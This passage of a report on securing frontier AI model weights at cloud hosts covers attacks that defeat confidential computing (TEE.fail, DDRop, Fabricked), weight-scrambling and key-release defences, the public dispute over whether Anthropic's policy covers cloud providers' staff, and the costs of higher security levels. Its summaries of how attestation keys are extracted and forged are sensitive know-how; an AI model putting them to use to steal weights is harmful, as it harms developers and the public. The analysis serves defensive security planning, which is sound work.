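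None of these benchmarks covers a frontier model with trillions of weights spread across several servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle under confidential computing. They also found that training on eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower with this protection on. But for inference on one well-configured server, speed is no longer a good reason to leave it off, even if the remaining slowdown adds to the price.

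### What researchers have broken

In 2025, academic teams published three attacks that defeated TEEs when the attacker had physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the third, TEE.fail, worked on newer DDR5 memory and defeated current protections from both Intel and AMD. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used TEE.fail to extract the secret keys that the processors use for attestation. They also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on those processors.

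A thief with a stolen attestation key could make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. If the developer's key service accepted the forged attestation, it would send the thief the key that decrypts the weights, and the thief would not need to break into the AI chip.

In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack on DDR5 machines. Memory encryption on these machines keeps data secret but does not verify that it is current, so the researchers could make a server use old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, they took control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effects on AMD machines were more limited and that the device used in the attack cost under $200. The attacker needs only brief access to the hardware but must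 already control the server's software.

Intel and AMD reply that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD told the researchers it had no plans to provide a fix. According to the same article, there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop.

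The companies have a point, since a provider can put guards and cameras around its servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organizations to vouch for their own machines, accepts that guarded cloud data centers resist these attacks better. It also explains that a full repair will take time because TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the way the processor encrypts memory, which its maker can change only in new hardware.

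But guarding the building does not keep out a technician who works there. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make it uneconomical for a machine's owner to read what is inside a TEE. However, a $200 device costs little compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent training a model.

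Attackers don't always need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read and change the protected memory of AMD machines using software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and could forge attestations. The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, and AMD has issued firmware updates. A provider has to install these updates quickly, and the developer's key service should refuse machines still running the old firmware.

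### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, a software system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes stolen memory harder to use. AI software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular order. An attacker can use that layout and order to work out which numbers belong to which part of the model, even without the software's own records. Jain and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed a neural network exactly by observing the data traveling to its chip.

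CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and spreads them over different parts of the chip's physical memory. It also limits how much useful information an attacker can collect from the connection between processor and chip. The model still runs normally because the software keeps a map of where the weights are. Jain and colleagues tested it with Llama and Qwen models and report speeds close to normal.

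The system needs no special hardware, so a developer could try to use it on chips without confidential computing, although the existing version relies on NVIDIA's software. It could also supplement confidential computing by making the unencrypted weights in the chip's memory harder to interpret.

But an attacker who controls the operating system or the virtualization software can find the map and defeat CloakLM. It therefore suits a developer that rents machines and runs its own software, but offers little protection on a resale service such as Bedrock, where the provider controls the software. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A thief who copies the weights still has all the numbers and can take as long as necessary to put them back in order.

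### A standard for releasing keys

The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, sets common rules for releasing decryption keys. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on infrastructure they control, such as a government's own cloud. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine that meets them.

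Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange between the machine and the broker. The machine requests a single-use challenge, then returns attestations from its processor and, if required, its AI chip. The attestations include the challenge, so an attacker cannot reuse an old one. The broker also checks whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this would not recover weights that someone had already copied in usable form.

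OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. The standard comes with 91 public tests, but these use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows that the software follows its own rules, but a developer would still have to test the actual machines before relying on them.

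Even with a correct test on real hardware, the broker could not distinguish a signature made by a genuine chip from one made with a key extracted from that chip. TEE.fail exposed this problem, and OPAQUE acknowledges it. A developer could reduce the risk by approving only individual machines that the provider has registered and guards, instead of every machine of the right type. A thief would then need the attestation key of one of those machines.

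### Which attackers it stops

Confidential computing is most useful against people who can reach the server only through software. If the hardware has no unpatched flaw, a criminal who takes over the host's operating system cannot read the weights in the TEE, and neither can another customer or a remote administrator. Confidential computing would therefore stop many of the criminals and insiders that SL3 is designed to defend against, as long as they could not change the rules for releasing the key.

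A technician would find it harder to steal the weights but might still manage it. DDRop requires both control of the software and access to the hardware, so a provider can make the attack much harder by never giving one employee both. It can also inspect servers for added devices after maintenance. Two employees working together, or a technician with help from an outside hacker, could still get around the division of duties.

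The technology mainly makes an attack by a state slower and more expensive. A state could recruit several employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or try to steal signing keys from the manufacturer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attacks among RAND's requirements for TEEs at SL4 and SL5. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope, so a server that relies on their current processors does not meet that requirement by itself.

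Security experts still consider confidential computing important. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The module would address the physical attacks that current products don't cover, but it still needs to be designed and built. Several members of the research team work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers.

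Until such hardware exists, a provider can run a model that most of its employees cannot read, but the developer still has to trust the company as a whole. The provider controls the software, employs the technicians and owns the building, and it could use all three to get at the weights.

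## Do developers' security promises cover the provider's own staff?

A developer can promise the public that it protects its weights from theft even if it has to trust its provider's staff. In November 2025, people argued publicly about whether Anthropic's promise covered theft by its cloud providers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started the dispute with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, published on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, replied.

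### Habryka's argument and the replies

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". Habryka starts from the premise that the list covers espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since Anthropic made no exception for companies that host its model.

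Karnofsky replied that this threat was out of scope because a footnote in the policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton gave the same answer in a brief email.

Habryka's argument also relies on his inference that Claude's weights sit in many of the three companies' ordinary data centers. Clinton did not dispute this and replied only that Anthropic had made no exceptions to its ASL-3 protections for cloud environments.

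Habryka argues that a senior executive at a provider could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the servers. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect the weights meant for a new server to a different machine. Habryka doubts that Anthropic has access to the cameras or to reliable records of who touched the servers. Even if it did, he thinks it would struggle to check that the provider was showing it the right machines. Karnofsky questioned the motive, saying he did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executives' approval.

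The last premise is that a competent team with physical access could copy the weights from a running server. Habryka cites the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which describes protections he says most data centers lack. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines but had no authorized access to the weights would find it quite difficult to copy them, though he said he was not personally confident of this.

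Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, and his complaint was that the company was not doing what it had promised in writing. He did not call the hosting arrangements reckless, and he said he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

Clinton's public reply leaves open whether Anthropic's security promises cover the provider's staff, because the answer depends on what the ASL-3 standard covers. If the standard excludes those staff, Anthropic can apply it in every data center and still leave the weights exposed to them.

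### Who counts as an insider

The footnote distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated ones out of scope. But it did not define the word "insider" itself, so the footnote leaves open whether an Amazon employee can be one.

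Karnofsky thought so. He read the definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as closer to his view than to Habryka's. He also argued that people with authorized access form a natural category because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them.

Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors, and the wording supports his reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees". In its list of changes, it justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". It used a different term for partners in a separate clause, which required it to document how its models would meet the standard in a "third-party partner's environment".

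Habryka says he discussed the policy with five to 15 people, and that nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He said he was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. He also asked Claude and Gemini, whose answers supported his reading, though a chatbot's answer to such a question depends heavily on how the user phrases it.

Karnofsky then narrowed his position. He said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights. In a later comment, he said the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop included partners' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

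The three readings give different answers for the same people:

| Person at the provider | If only Anthropic's staff are insiders | If anyone with access to the machines is an insider | If only people authorized to access the weights are sophisticated insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who can open the server | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Engineer authorized to handle the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
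| Executive who can order access to the server but has no authorization for the weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |

Karnofsky's narrower definition therefore grants much of what Habryka claimed about the promise. Under it, Anthropic still has to show that its protections work against most of the provider's staff, including executives without authorization. Habryka still could not tell which executives Anthropic considered authorized. If they included the heads of Google's AI division or of Microsoft, the promise would not cover the people with the strongest motive.

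The definition also changes how many people Anthropic has to guard against. Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky published a count, but Habryka estimated that counting everyone with access to the machines would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought most of the people who met his definition worked at Anthropic.

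Suppose each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of agreeing to help a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is about 1 percent with 100 people and about 26 percent with 3,000.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also depends on how many people it covers. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the broader exclusion as a minor revision. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under the standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It expected this to happen more often through tricks that defeat the model's safeguards than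 through theft, and thought a few employees capable of theft added little risk. That argument is weaker if the people capable of theft also include thousands whom Anthropic neither hired nor vetted.

Anthropic could also have argued that the cloud companies fell under another exclusion in its policy, which covered about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's and the ability to develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka considered this reading and rejected it, partly because the companies would not need such an attack to steal weights from their own servers. But the clause describes what attackers are capable of, whatever method they choose, and Google employs full-time researchers to look for unknown flaws. His other objection is stronger. If Amazon and Google are on the list, many other organizations probably belong there too, and it becomes hard to keep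 the list to about ten. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky used this defense in the discussion.

### Could the provider's staff do it?

A provider acting as a company could probably access the weights, whatever the policy promised. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop can defeat confidential computing, and splitting control of the software and hardware between two teams does not stop an executive who can give orders to both.

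The theft would still be difficult to carry out and hide. A frontier model is spread over many chips, so the team would have to read all of them or get the decryption key. If the developer runs its own key service, a request from a diverted server would appear in the developer's records. The executive would also need help from technicians, network engineers and whoever keeps the access logs, any of whom might report the theft.

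In an earlier forum discussion of the same claim, another commenter objected that Habryka had not shown the existing controls were insufficient. They noted that cloud providers guard their buildings against insiders and that some run top-secret computing for the US government. Habryka replied that Claude seemed to run in ordinary data centers, which lack the precautions of the classified ones. He offered to bet at two-to-one odds that an independent expert would think Anthropic was not robust against senior people at its providers.

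A provider's access to the machines does not prove that its other controls would fail, but Anthropic has not published enough about its arrangements for an outsider to judge those controls.

Habryka also wrote, more speculatively, that Microsoft's data centers had a reputation for much weaker security than Amazon's or Google's. He guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now reach Claude's weights, but stressed that he was not confident. His evidence was mainly that reputation and another researcher's concern.

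### Would a provider try?

Habryka thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such work. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 percent. The 6 percent figure covers deciding to try to steal any competitor's weights by such means, so the chance of a successful theft from Anthropic would be lower.

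These are one person's rough guesses, and the year since then provides little evidence about their accuracy. No such attempt has become public, but an attempt was unlikely even if the 6 percent forecast was right.

In an exchange on Twitter, Habryka described a hypothetical case in which stealing might look profitable. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Anthropic's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely. The theft would then be worth about 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, it would break even if exposure cost the company 30 percent of its value:

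0.30 × 0.10 = 0.10 × 0.30

Habryka's opponent replied that executives would not make this calculation, because the theft would probably be a felony and could send them to prison. Habryka answered that executives under pressure sometimes commit felonies, as when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen's case shows that a large company can carry out a fraud involving many employees. But the calculation leaves out the executives' personal risk and assumes that the stolen weights would give the company a large advantage. To gain that advantage, the company would have to let its own researchers study or use the weights, so more people would know about the theft.

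The motive to steal a model is strongest where the host is also a rival. Google develops Gemini and also runs Claude for Anthropic. Microsoft sells its own models, holds a large stake in OpenAI, and now hosts Claude too. A rival's researchers could study a stolen model's architecture or distill the model into their own.

Hosting revenue and investments, however, give cloud providers reasons not to steal from developers. If Amazon stole from Anthropic, it would risk losing Anthropic's ten-year commitment to AWS, worth over $10 billion a year on average. Other customers might leave too, since they also store secrets on Amazon's machines. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, which would lose value if a theft damaged the company.

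Owning shares in a developer weakens a rival provider's motive to steal its weights but doesn't remove it, and the effect depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a provider owns 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, and a theft cuts the developer's value by a fifth. The provider loses $10 billion on its shares, while the other owners lose $90 billion. If the provider's own AI products gained more than $10 billion from the theft, it could still profit overall. The risk of losing customers or going to prison probably deters providers more than a shareholding does.

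For these reasons, an order from a provider's executives seems unlikely in normal conditions. It could become more likely if one model gave its owner a decisive commercial advantage, or if the provider expected to lose the developer's business anyway. Karnofsky also acknowledged that executives might be more willing to give such an order once AI was far more capable.

These company-wide incentives do little to restrain an individual employee. A technician who sells a copy of the weights to a criminal group does not bear the cost of Amazon's lost contracts, and a spy working at a data center may want to see the provider harmed. The provider's concern for its reputation protects against such employees only if it leads the company to vet and monitor its staff properly. Karnofsky's case for the exclusion is also weakest for these employees. He was mainly worried about individual terrorists and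 small terrorist groups, and thought that a cloud executive's theft would add little to that risk, but a technician might sell the weights to such terrorists.

### What developers promise now

During the dispute, Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy, in order of preference. Anthropic could make an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version, though he thought the policy had become too detailed.

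Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed much of that detail. Version 3.4, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in force since July, does not define "insider" and no longer has the clause about third-party environments. Anthropic now considers lists of specific controls too rigid for setting future requirements. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and one of its executives must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But the policy no longer gives this executive a specific test to apply to a partner's data center.

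The strictest language on insiders is in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe. That wording implies that some insiders are not employees. However, the restrictions Anthropic then describes are for a developer's own employees and contractors, up to its chief executive, and it does not mention the host's staff.

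At the same stage, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. However, companies that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If cloud hosts such as Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow its recommendation without protecting Claude from them. This exception makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, since a company that follows strict safety rules is less likely to cause one with a stolen model. It would not protect Anthropic's commercial interests, because a rival can follow those rules and still want its competitor's weights.

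More of the commitment now depends on the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the protections it describes there or to report noteworthy changes. The second report came out in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 still covers corporate espionage and still excludes sophisticated insiders after the rewrite, the two categories at the center of the dispute.

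The report also discusses the hosting problem more openly. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of unknown software flaws.

Anthropic lists ten controls for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, restrictions on where in the cloud it stores files, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Most of them would help more against a thief who takes over one of Anthropic's accounts than against a technician who reads a server's memory directly, since the technician would not need to log in or ask anyone at Anthropic for approval. The public version of the report also omits caveats about six of the ten controls and does not identify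 which six.

An outside reviewer could see those caveats, but the policy requires a full external review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on the policy, can also request a review. It had not requested one when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August report.

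The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for security controls on models with "High" capability. OpenAI runs its models largely on other companies' machines, so the strength of that commitment depends on whether the controls also work against those companies' staff.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. RAND's 2024 study does not clearly count a host's staff as insiders, so using its levels does not settle whether they are. A commenter who searched the study during the dispute found that its examples of insiders were almost always only employees. This gap matters less for Google because it runs Gemini largely in its own data centers, where most people with access to the servers work for Google.

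## What does the extra security cost, and who pays?

Bringing Anthropic's less secure providers up to the level of the best would cost money, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much SL3, SL4 or SL5 adds to the cost of a data center. In 2024, RAND wrote that sufficient security would require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", without giving an amount. The tens of billions of dollars that Nevo suggests for government-owned sites would pay for whole data centers, not just their protection. Anyone who wants a figure has to add up the costs of the individual parts, and only some of those have public prices.

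### Where the money goes

| Cost | What causes it | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Guarded entrances, shielding, equipment that limits outgoing data | Number and size of sites |
| Staff and vetting | Background checks, escorts, guards and monitoring around the clock | Number of sites and shifts |
| Lost throughput | Encryption and checks that slow the chips | Number of chips |
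| Idle capacity | Machines reserved for one developer that nobody else can use when demand is low | Number of reserved chips; swings in demand |
| Slower engineering | Approvals, separate networks, restricted tools | Number of engineers; frequency of changes |
| Fewer usable sites | Buildings, regions or chips that don't meet the requirements | Strictness of the requirements |

A provider pays for guards and walls at every site, and a site with a hundred thousand chips needs only somewhat more of both than a site with a thousand. The costs of lost throughput and idle capacity grow with the number of chips, so they matter most at large sites.

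Requiring people to work in pairs doubles the staff needed for each post. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time people once holidays and illness are included. The SL5 draft requires at least two fully vetted people in the protected area together, so each post needs about ten. At an illustrative $200,000 per person per year, including vetting and training, each two-person post would cost $2 million a year.

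Slower engineering is the hardest cost to estimate, and the developer bears most of it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as US government programs do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also thought it would be extremely hard to get a developer's best engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data center. As an illustration, if a developer employed 1,000 engineers at $500,000 a year each and security rules slowed them by 10 percent, the lost work would be worth $50 million a year in salaries. If the rules also delayed a new model, the developer could lose far more in sales.

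### What the price lists show

Confidential computing has the clearest prices because cloud companies sell it as an option. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of about 98 cents an hour for each H100 chip, plus small fees for processor cores and memory. The total is about $1.10 an hour on Google's standard machine with one H100. Without confidential computing, that machine's lowest price is $8,014.71 a month, or about $10.98 an hour, according to *a3-highgpu-1g*, a page on the independent price-tracking site CloudPrice. The protection therefore adds about 10 percent to the machine's price.

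Microsoft seems to charge nothing extra for a confidential machine. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* lists one with a single H100 at $6.98 an hour in Microsoft's East US 2 region. Holori's *Azure standard nc40adsh100 v5 Price* lists the same price for an ordinary machine of the same size in the East US region. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Holori's page misidentifies the chip as an older model, though the product name, core count and memory all fit.

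| Comparison | Ordinary price per hour | Protected or government price per hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, one H100, confidential computing | $6.98 | $6.98 | None |
| Google, one H100, confidential computing | $10.98 | $12.08 | 10% |
| AWS, eight B200s, government region | $98.84 | $102.96 | 4% |
| AWS, eight B300s, government region | $112.32 | $117.00 | 4% |

These are list prices, and a developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips negotiates its own prices. Google's surcharge is a flat amount, so it could be a larger percentage increase for a customer with a large discount. If a developer paid half the list price for the machine but the full surcharge, protection would add 20 percent to the machine's price. Prices also don't show what the protection costs the provider. Microsoft may charge nothing extra because the protection costs it little, or because it wants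 customers to try it.

The government prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* as of August 2026 and apply to GovCloud, a separate set of AWS regions for US government work. The 4 percent premium is smaller than some ordinary differences between regions. For example, AWS charged 10 percent more for an H100 machine in Ohio than in London. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* puts the government region 17.8 percent above AWS's cheapest region for a selection of general-purpose machines, but part of that gap also reflects location. None of these premiums measures the cost of protecting weights from theft, because GovCloud exists to meet government rules in general.

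Protected machines are also harder to find. Microsoft offers its confidential H100 machine in only four regions, and it costs 13 percent more in two of them than in East US 2. GovCloud's eastern region has 561 of the 1,424 types of machine that AWS sells. AWS's August list of reservable AI chips included B200s and B300s in GovCloud but no Trainium chips, on which Anthropic relies heavily. To move Claude to GovCloud, Anthropic might have to adapt its software to different chips, and the hourly price doesn't include the cost of that work.

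Public prices are less informative about the cost of having a server to oneself. AWS lists the same hourly price per H100, $5.19, for a machine with one chip as for a machine with eight. An eight-chip machine usually fills a server, so a developer that rents one is probably already the server's only customer, at no extra cost per chip. A developer that reserves a whole building does pay extra, because it has to pay for chips it isn't using.

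All these premiums are small compared with ordinary changes in the price of renting chips. AWS cut the pay-as-you-go price of H100 machines by 44 percent in June 2025 (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*). The price of reserving such a machine in Ohio rose 32 percent, from $31.46 an hour in March 2025 to $41.53 in August 2026. A developer that can absorb these changes can also afford a 10 percent surcharge, if protection adds no more than that.

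### Government approval and classified rooms

RAND's SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest level of US government approval for cloud services. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Security* (2024) examined what FedRAMP approval costs at all levels. Eight providers estimated they spent a combined $12.4 million from 2020 to 2022, with individual estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

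Much of that range comes from differences in what the providers counted. One reported about $367,000 but included only the outside assessor's fee. A small company reported $3 million for the assessor, labor, contractors and changes to its systems. Four of the eight left out labor and contractors, so the higher figures are probably closer to the full cost.

Federal Times (2016) reported that four providers had spent an average of $2.25 million each on initial approval: $1.1 million on engineering, $500,000 on outside assessment, $400,000 on documents and $250,000 on reviews and updates. They then spent another $1 million a year on continuous monitoring, so monitoring would cost more than the approval within three years.

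The few million dollars that FedRAMP approval costs is very little for a company that builds AI data centers. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) puts the cost of building and equipping a 500-megawatt site at $25 billion to $30 billion. The estimate is one author's and assumes the site generates its own power, a design he believed no data center was using yet. Even if an ordinary site cost half as much, the approval would be a tiny fraction of the total.

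Secure buildings cost more. The SL5 draft borrows from the US government's rules for classified rooms, known as SCIFs. In 2025, the trade magazine Area Development put the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. If a 500-megawatt site had an illustrative one million square feet of protected space, that space would cost $350 million to $1 billion at those prices, or about 1 to 4 percent of $25 billion to $30 billion.

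The actual added cost could be lower, because those prices cover the whole room and the provider would have had to build an ordinary hall anyway. It could also be higher, because a data hall needs far more power cables and cooling pipes than an office, and signals could escape wherever one passes through a shielded wall. The shielded racks in the SL5 draft would add further cost. In *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), the US Army Corps of Engineers adjusts its early estimates for a room's size, risk, location and required protection against emissions, so an average price per square foot is a poor guide to any particular site.

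### From machine-hours to answers

Users pay for answers, so the cost per unit of output matters more than the cost of a machine. Suppose a machine costs *C* per hour and produces *Q* tokens per hour. Security raises the hourly cost by a share *s* and reduces output by a share *h*. The cost per token then changes from *C*/*Q* to *C*(1 + *s*)/*Q*(1 − *h*), which means it is multiplied by

(1 + *s*) / (1 − *h*)

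If security adds an illustrative 5 percent to costs and reduces throughput by 7 percent, each token costs about 13 percent more (1.05/0.93 ≈ 1.13). The increase is larger than 5 plus 7 because the operator needs extra machines to replace the lost output and has to protect those machines too.

A large loss of throughput raises the cost of each token more than the same percentage increase in a machine's hourly price. Losing half the output doubles the cost per token, as doubling the hourly price would, and losing three-quarters quadruples it. Security that adds a few guards is therefore easier to afford than security that leaves chips idle.

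Researchers measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on protected H100 chips. Putting that loss and Google's listed 10 percent surcharge into the same formula makes each token about 15 to 20 percent more expensive. Microsoft appears to add no surcharge, so the increase there is about 4 to 9 percent. These estimates cover only confidential computing. Reaching SL3 also requires vetting, monitoring and outside tests, and the price lists don't show how much of that work a provider already does.

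Idle time raises the cost per token, just as lost throughput does. If machines shared by many customers are busy 70 percent of the time and one developer's reserved machines are busy 60 percent of the time, the developer pays about 17 percent more (70/60) for each hour of useful work. Combined with the 13 percent increase from the earlier example, this raises the cost per token by about 32 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that a developer planning a dedicated site should worry at least as much about keeping the chips busy as about encryption.

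A developer can reduce idle time by running other work on its machines when users are asleep, such as training, research or large jobs that customers don't need immediately. That work has to come from the developer itself or from someone else it trusts inside the protected site, whereas an ordinary cloud region has many more customers, with different busy hours.

### The advantage of large sites

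A provider can spread the fixed costs of security over all the accelerators (AI chips) at a site. Suppose these costs are $20 million a year, which would pay for ten of the two-person posts described earlier and nothing else. A year has 8,760 hours, so the cost per accelerator-hour is $20 million divided by the product of 8,760 and the number of accelerators.

| Accelerators at the site | Security cost per accelerator-hour | Share of AWS's $5.19 price for an H100 |
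|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.28 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 23 cents | 4% |
| 100,000 | 2 cents | 0.4% |

Protection that costs a large site two cents would make a small one uncompetitive. A neocloud with 1,000 chips would need to raise its prices by almost half, lose money or offer less security. It might do better to rent space in a building that another company has already secured, where several tenants share the cost of guards and walls. But it would then have to trust the building's owner, and the other tenants would bring in their own staff and visitors.

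Even a large company can have high security costs per chip if its chips are spread over many buildings, because each building needs its own guards. A hyperscaler with 100,000 suitable chips spread evenly over 100 buildings has only 1,000 in each. It can still share a central security team and the cost of designing the system across those buildings, which a neocloud with a single building can't do.

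### Three sites or thirty

If hardening each site costs a fixed $20 million a year, a developer would spend $600 million a year to harden 30 sites, or $60 million to harden three. Spread over 300,000 accelerators in total, that is 23 cents per accelerator-hour with 30 sites and two cents with three. Using fewer sites also means there are fewer copies of the weights to steal.

The extra security makes users wait longer. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a user 10,000 kilometers from the nearest site waits at least a tenth of a second for a signal's round trip. Someone waiting half a minute for a long answer would not notice the delay. It would be more annoying in a spoken conversation, and it would add up for an AI agent that has to make hundreds of short exchanges one after another.

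Some customers must also keep their data in a particular country or region. Three sites can satisfy such rules in at most three countries, unless the rules allow a wider area such as the European Union. The developer must then either give up revenue from the other markets or serve them from ordinary sites, where copies of the weights would be less well protected. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon expands inference in Asia and Europe, which suggests that Anthropic sees value in serving customers from nearby sites.

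Reliability may be an even bigger obstacle. If one of three equal sites fails, the other two have to take over its work, so the developer needs 50 percent more chips than it normally uses. With 30 equal sites, it needs only about 3 percent more. A service that normally uses 300,000 chips would need about 150,000 spares with three sites and about 10,000 with 30. At AWS's listed H100 price, the additional 140,000 chips would cost over $6 billion a year, more than ten times the $540 million saved on security.

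A developer would therefore concentrate its service in three sites only if it had a use for the spare chips. It could run training or research on them and interrupt that work in an emergency. It could also accept slower service when a site fails, or switch some users to a smaller model.

A mixed arrangement avoids some of these problems. The developer could keep its most capable model at a few hardened sites and run smaller models in many ordinary regions. Most simple requests would then stay near the user, while difficult ones would travel further. This works only if customers accept the smaller models for most tasks and the developer can tolerate the theft of those models. Rules about where data can be sent would still keep some customers from using the most capable model.

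### Who bears the cost

The type of contract determines who pays first. A developer that rents machines by the hour bears the lost throughput, because it pays the same rent for fewer tokens. The provider pays for guards, vetting and shielding, and can try to recover the money through a surcharge. On a resale service such as Bedrock, customers typically pay per token, so lost throughput reduces what the provider can sell. The provider's agreement with the developer determines how they split that loss. At a dedicated site, the developer may also have to pay for chips it isn't using.

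Who pays in the end depends more on the market. AWS says it regularly adjusts its reservation prices to supply and demand. In a shortage, customers bid the price up until some of them drop out. A provider whose guards become more expensive can't raise that price to cover the increase, so the money comes out of its profit margin.

But a chip shortage also lets the provider choose its customers. If a developer asks for stricter vetting or access to the provider's logs, the provider can rent the same chips to someone less demanding. A developer that wants unusual protection will probably have to pay for it directly or offer something else, such as a long commitment. Anthropic's ten-year commitment to AWS gives it more to bargain with than most developers have.

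Lost throughput is also more expensive in a shortage, because the operator can't rent more chips to make up for it. Suppose a chip costs $5 an hour and produces answers that sell for $12. If the operator could get more chips, a 7 percent loss would cost about 35 cents an hour in extra rent. If it can't, it loses 84 cents an hour in sales. This gives a developer with more demand than its chips can serve a reason to put off any protection that slows the service.

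When chips are plentiful, competition pushes the rental price down toward the provider's costs, leaving little margin to absorb added security costs. If all providers face the same security costs, the market price will eventually rise to cover them, because providers won't keep building data centers that lose money. A provider that improves its security alone can recover the cost only from customers who will pay more for it.

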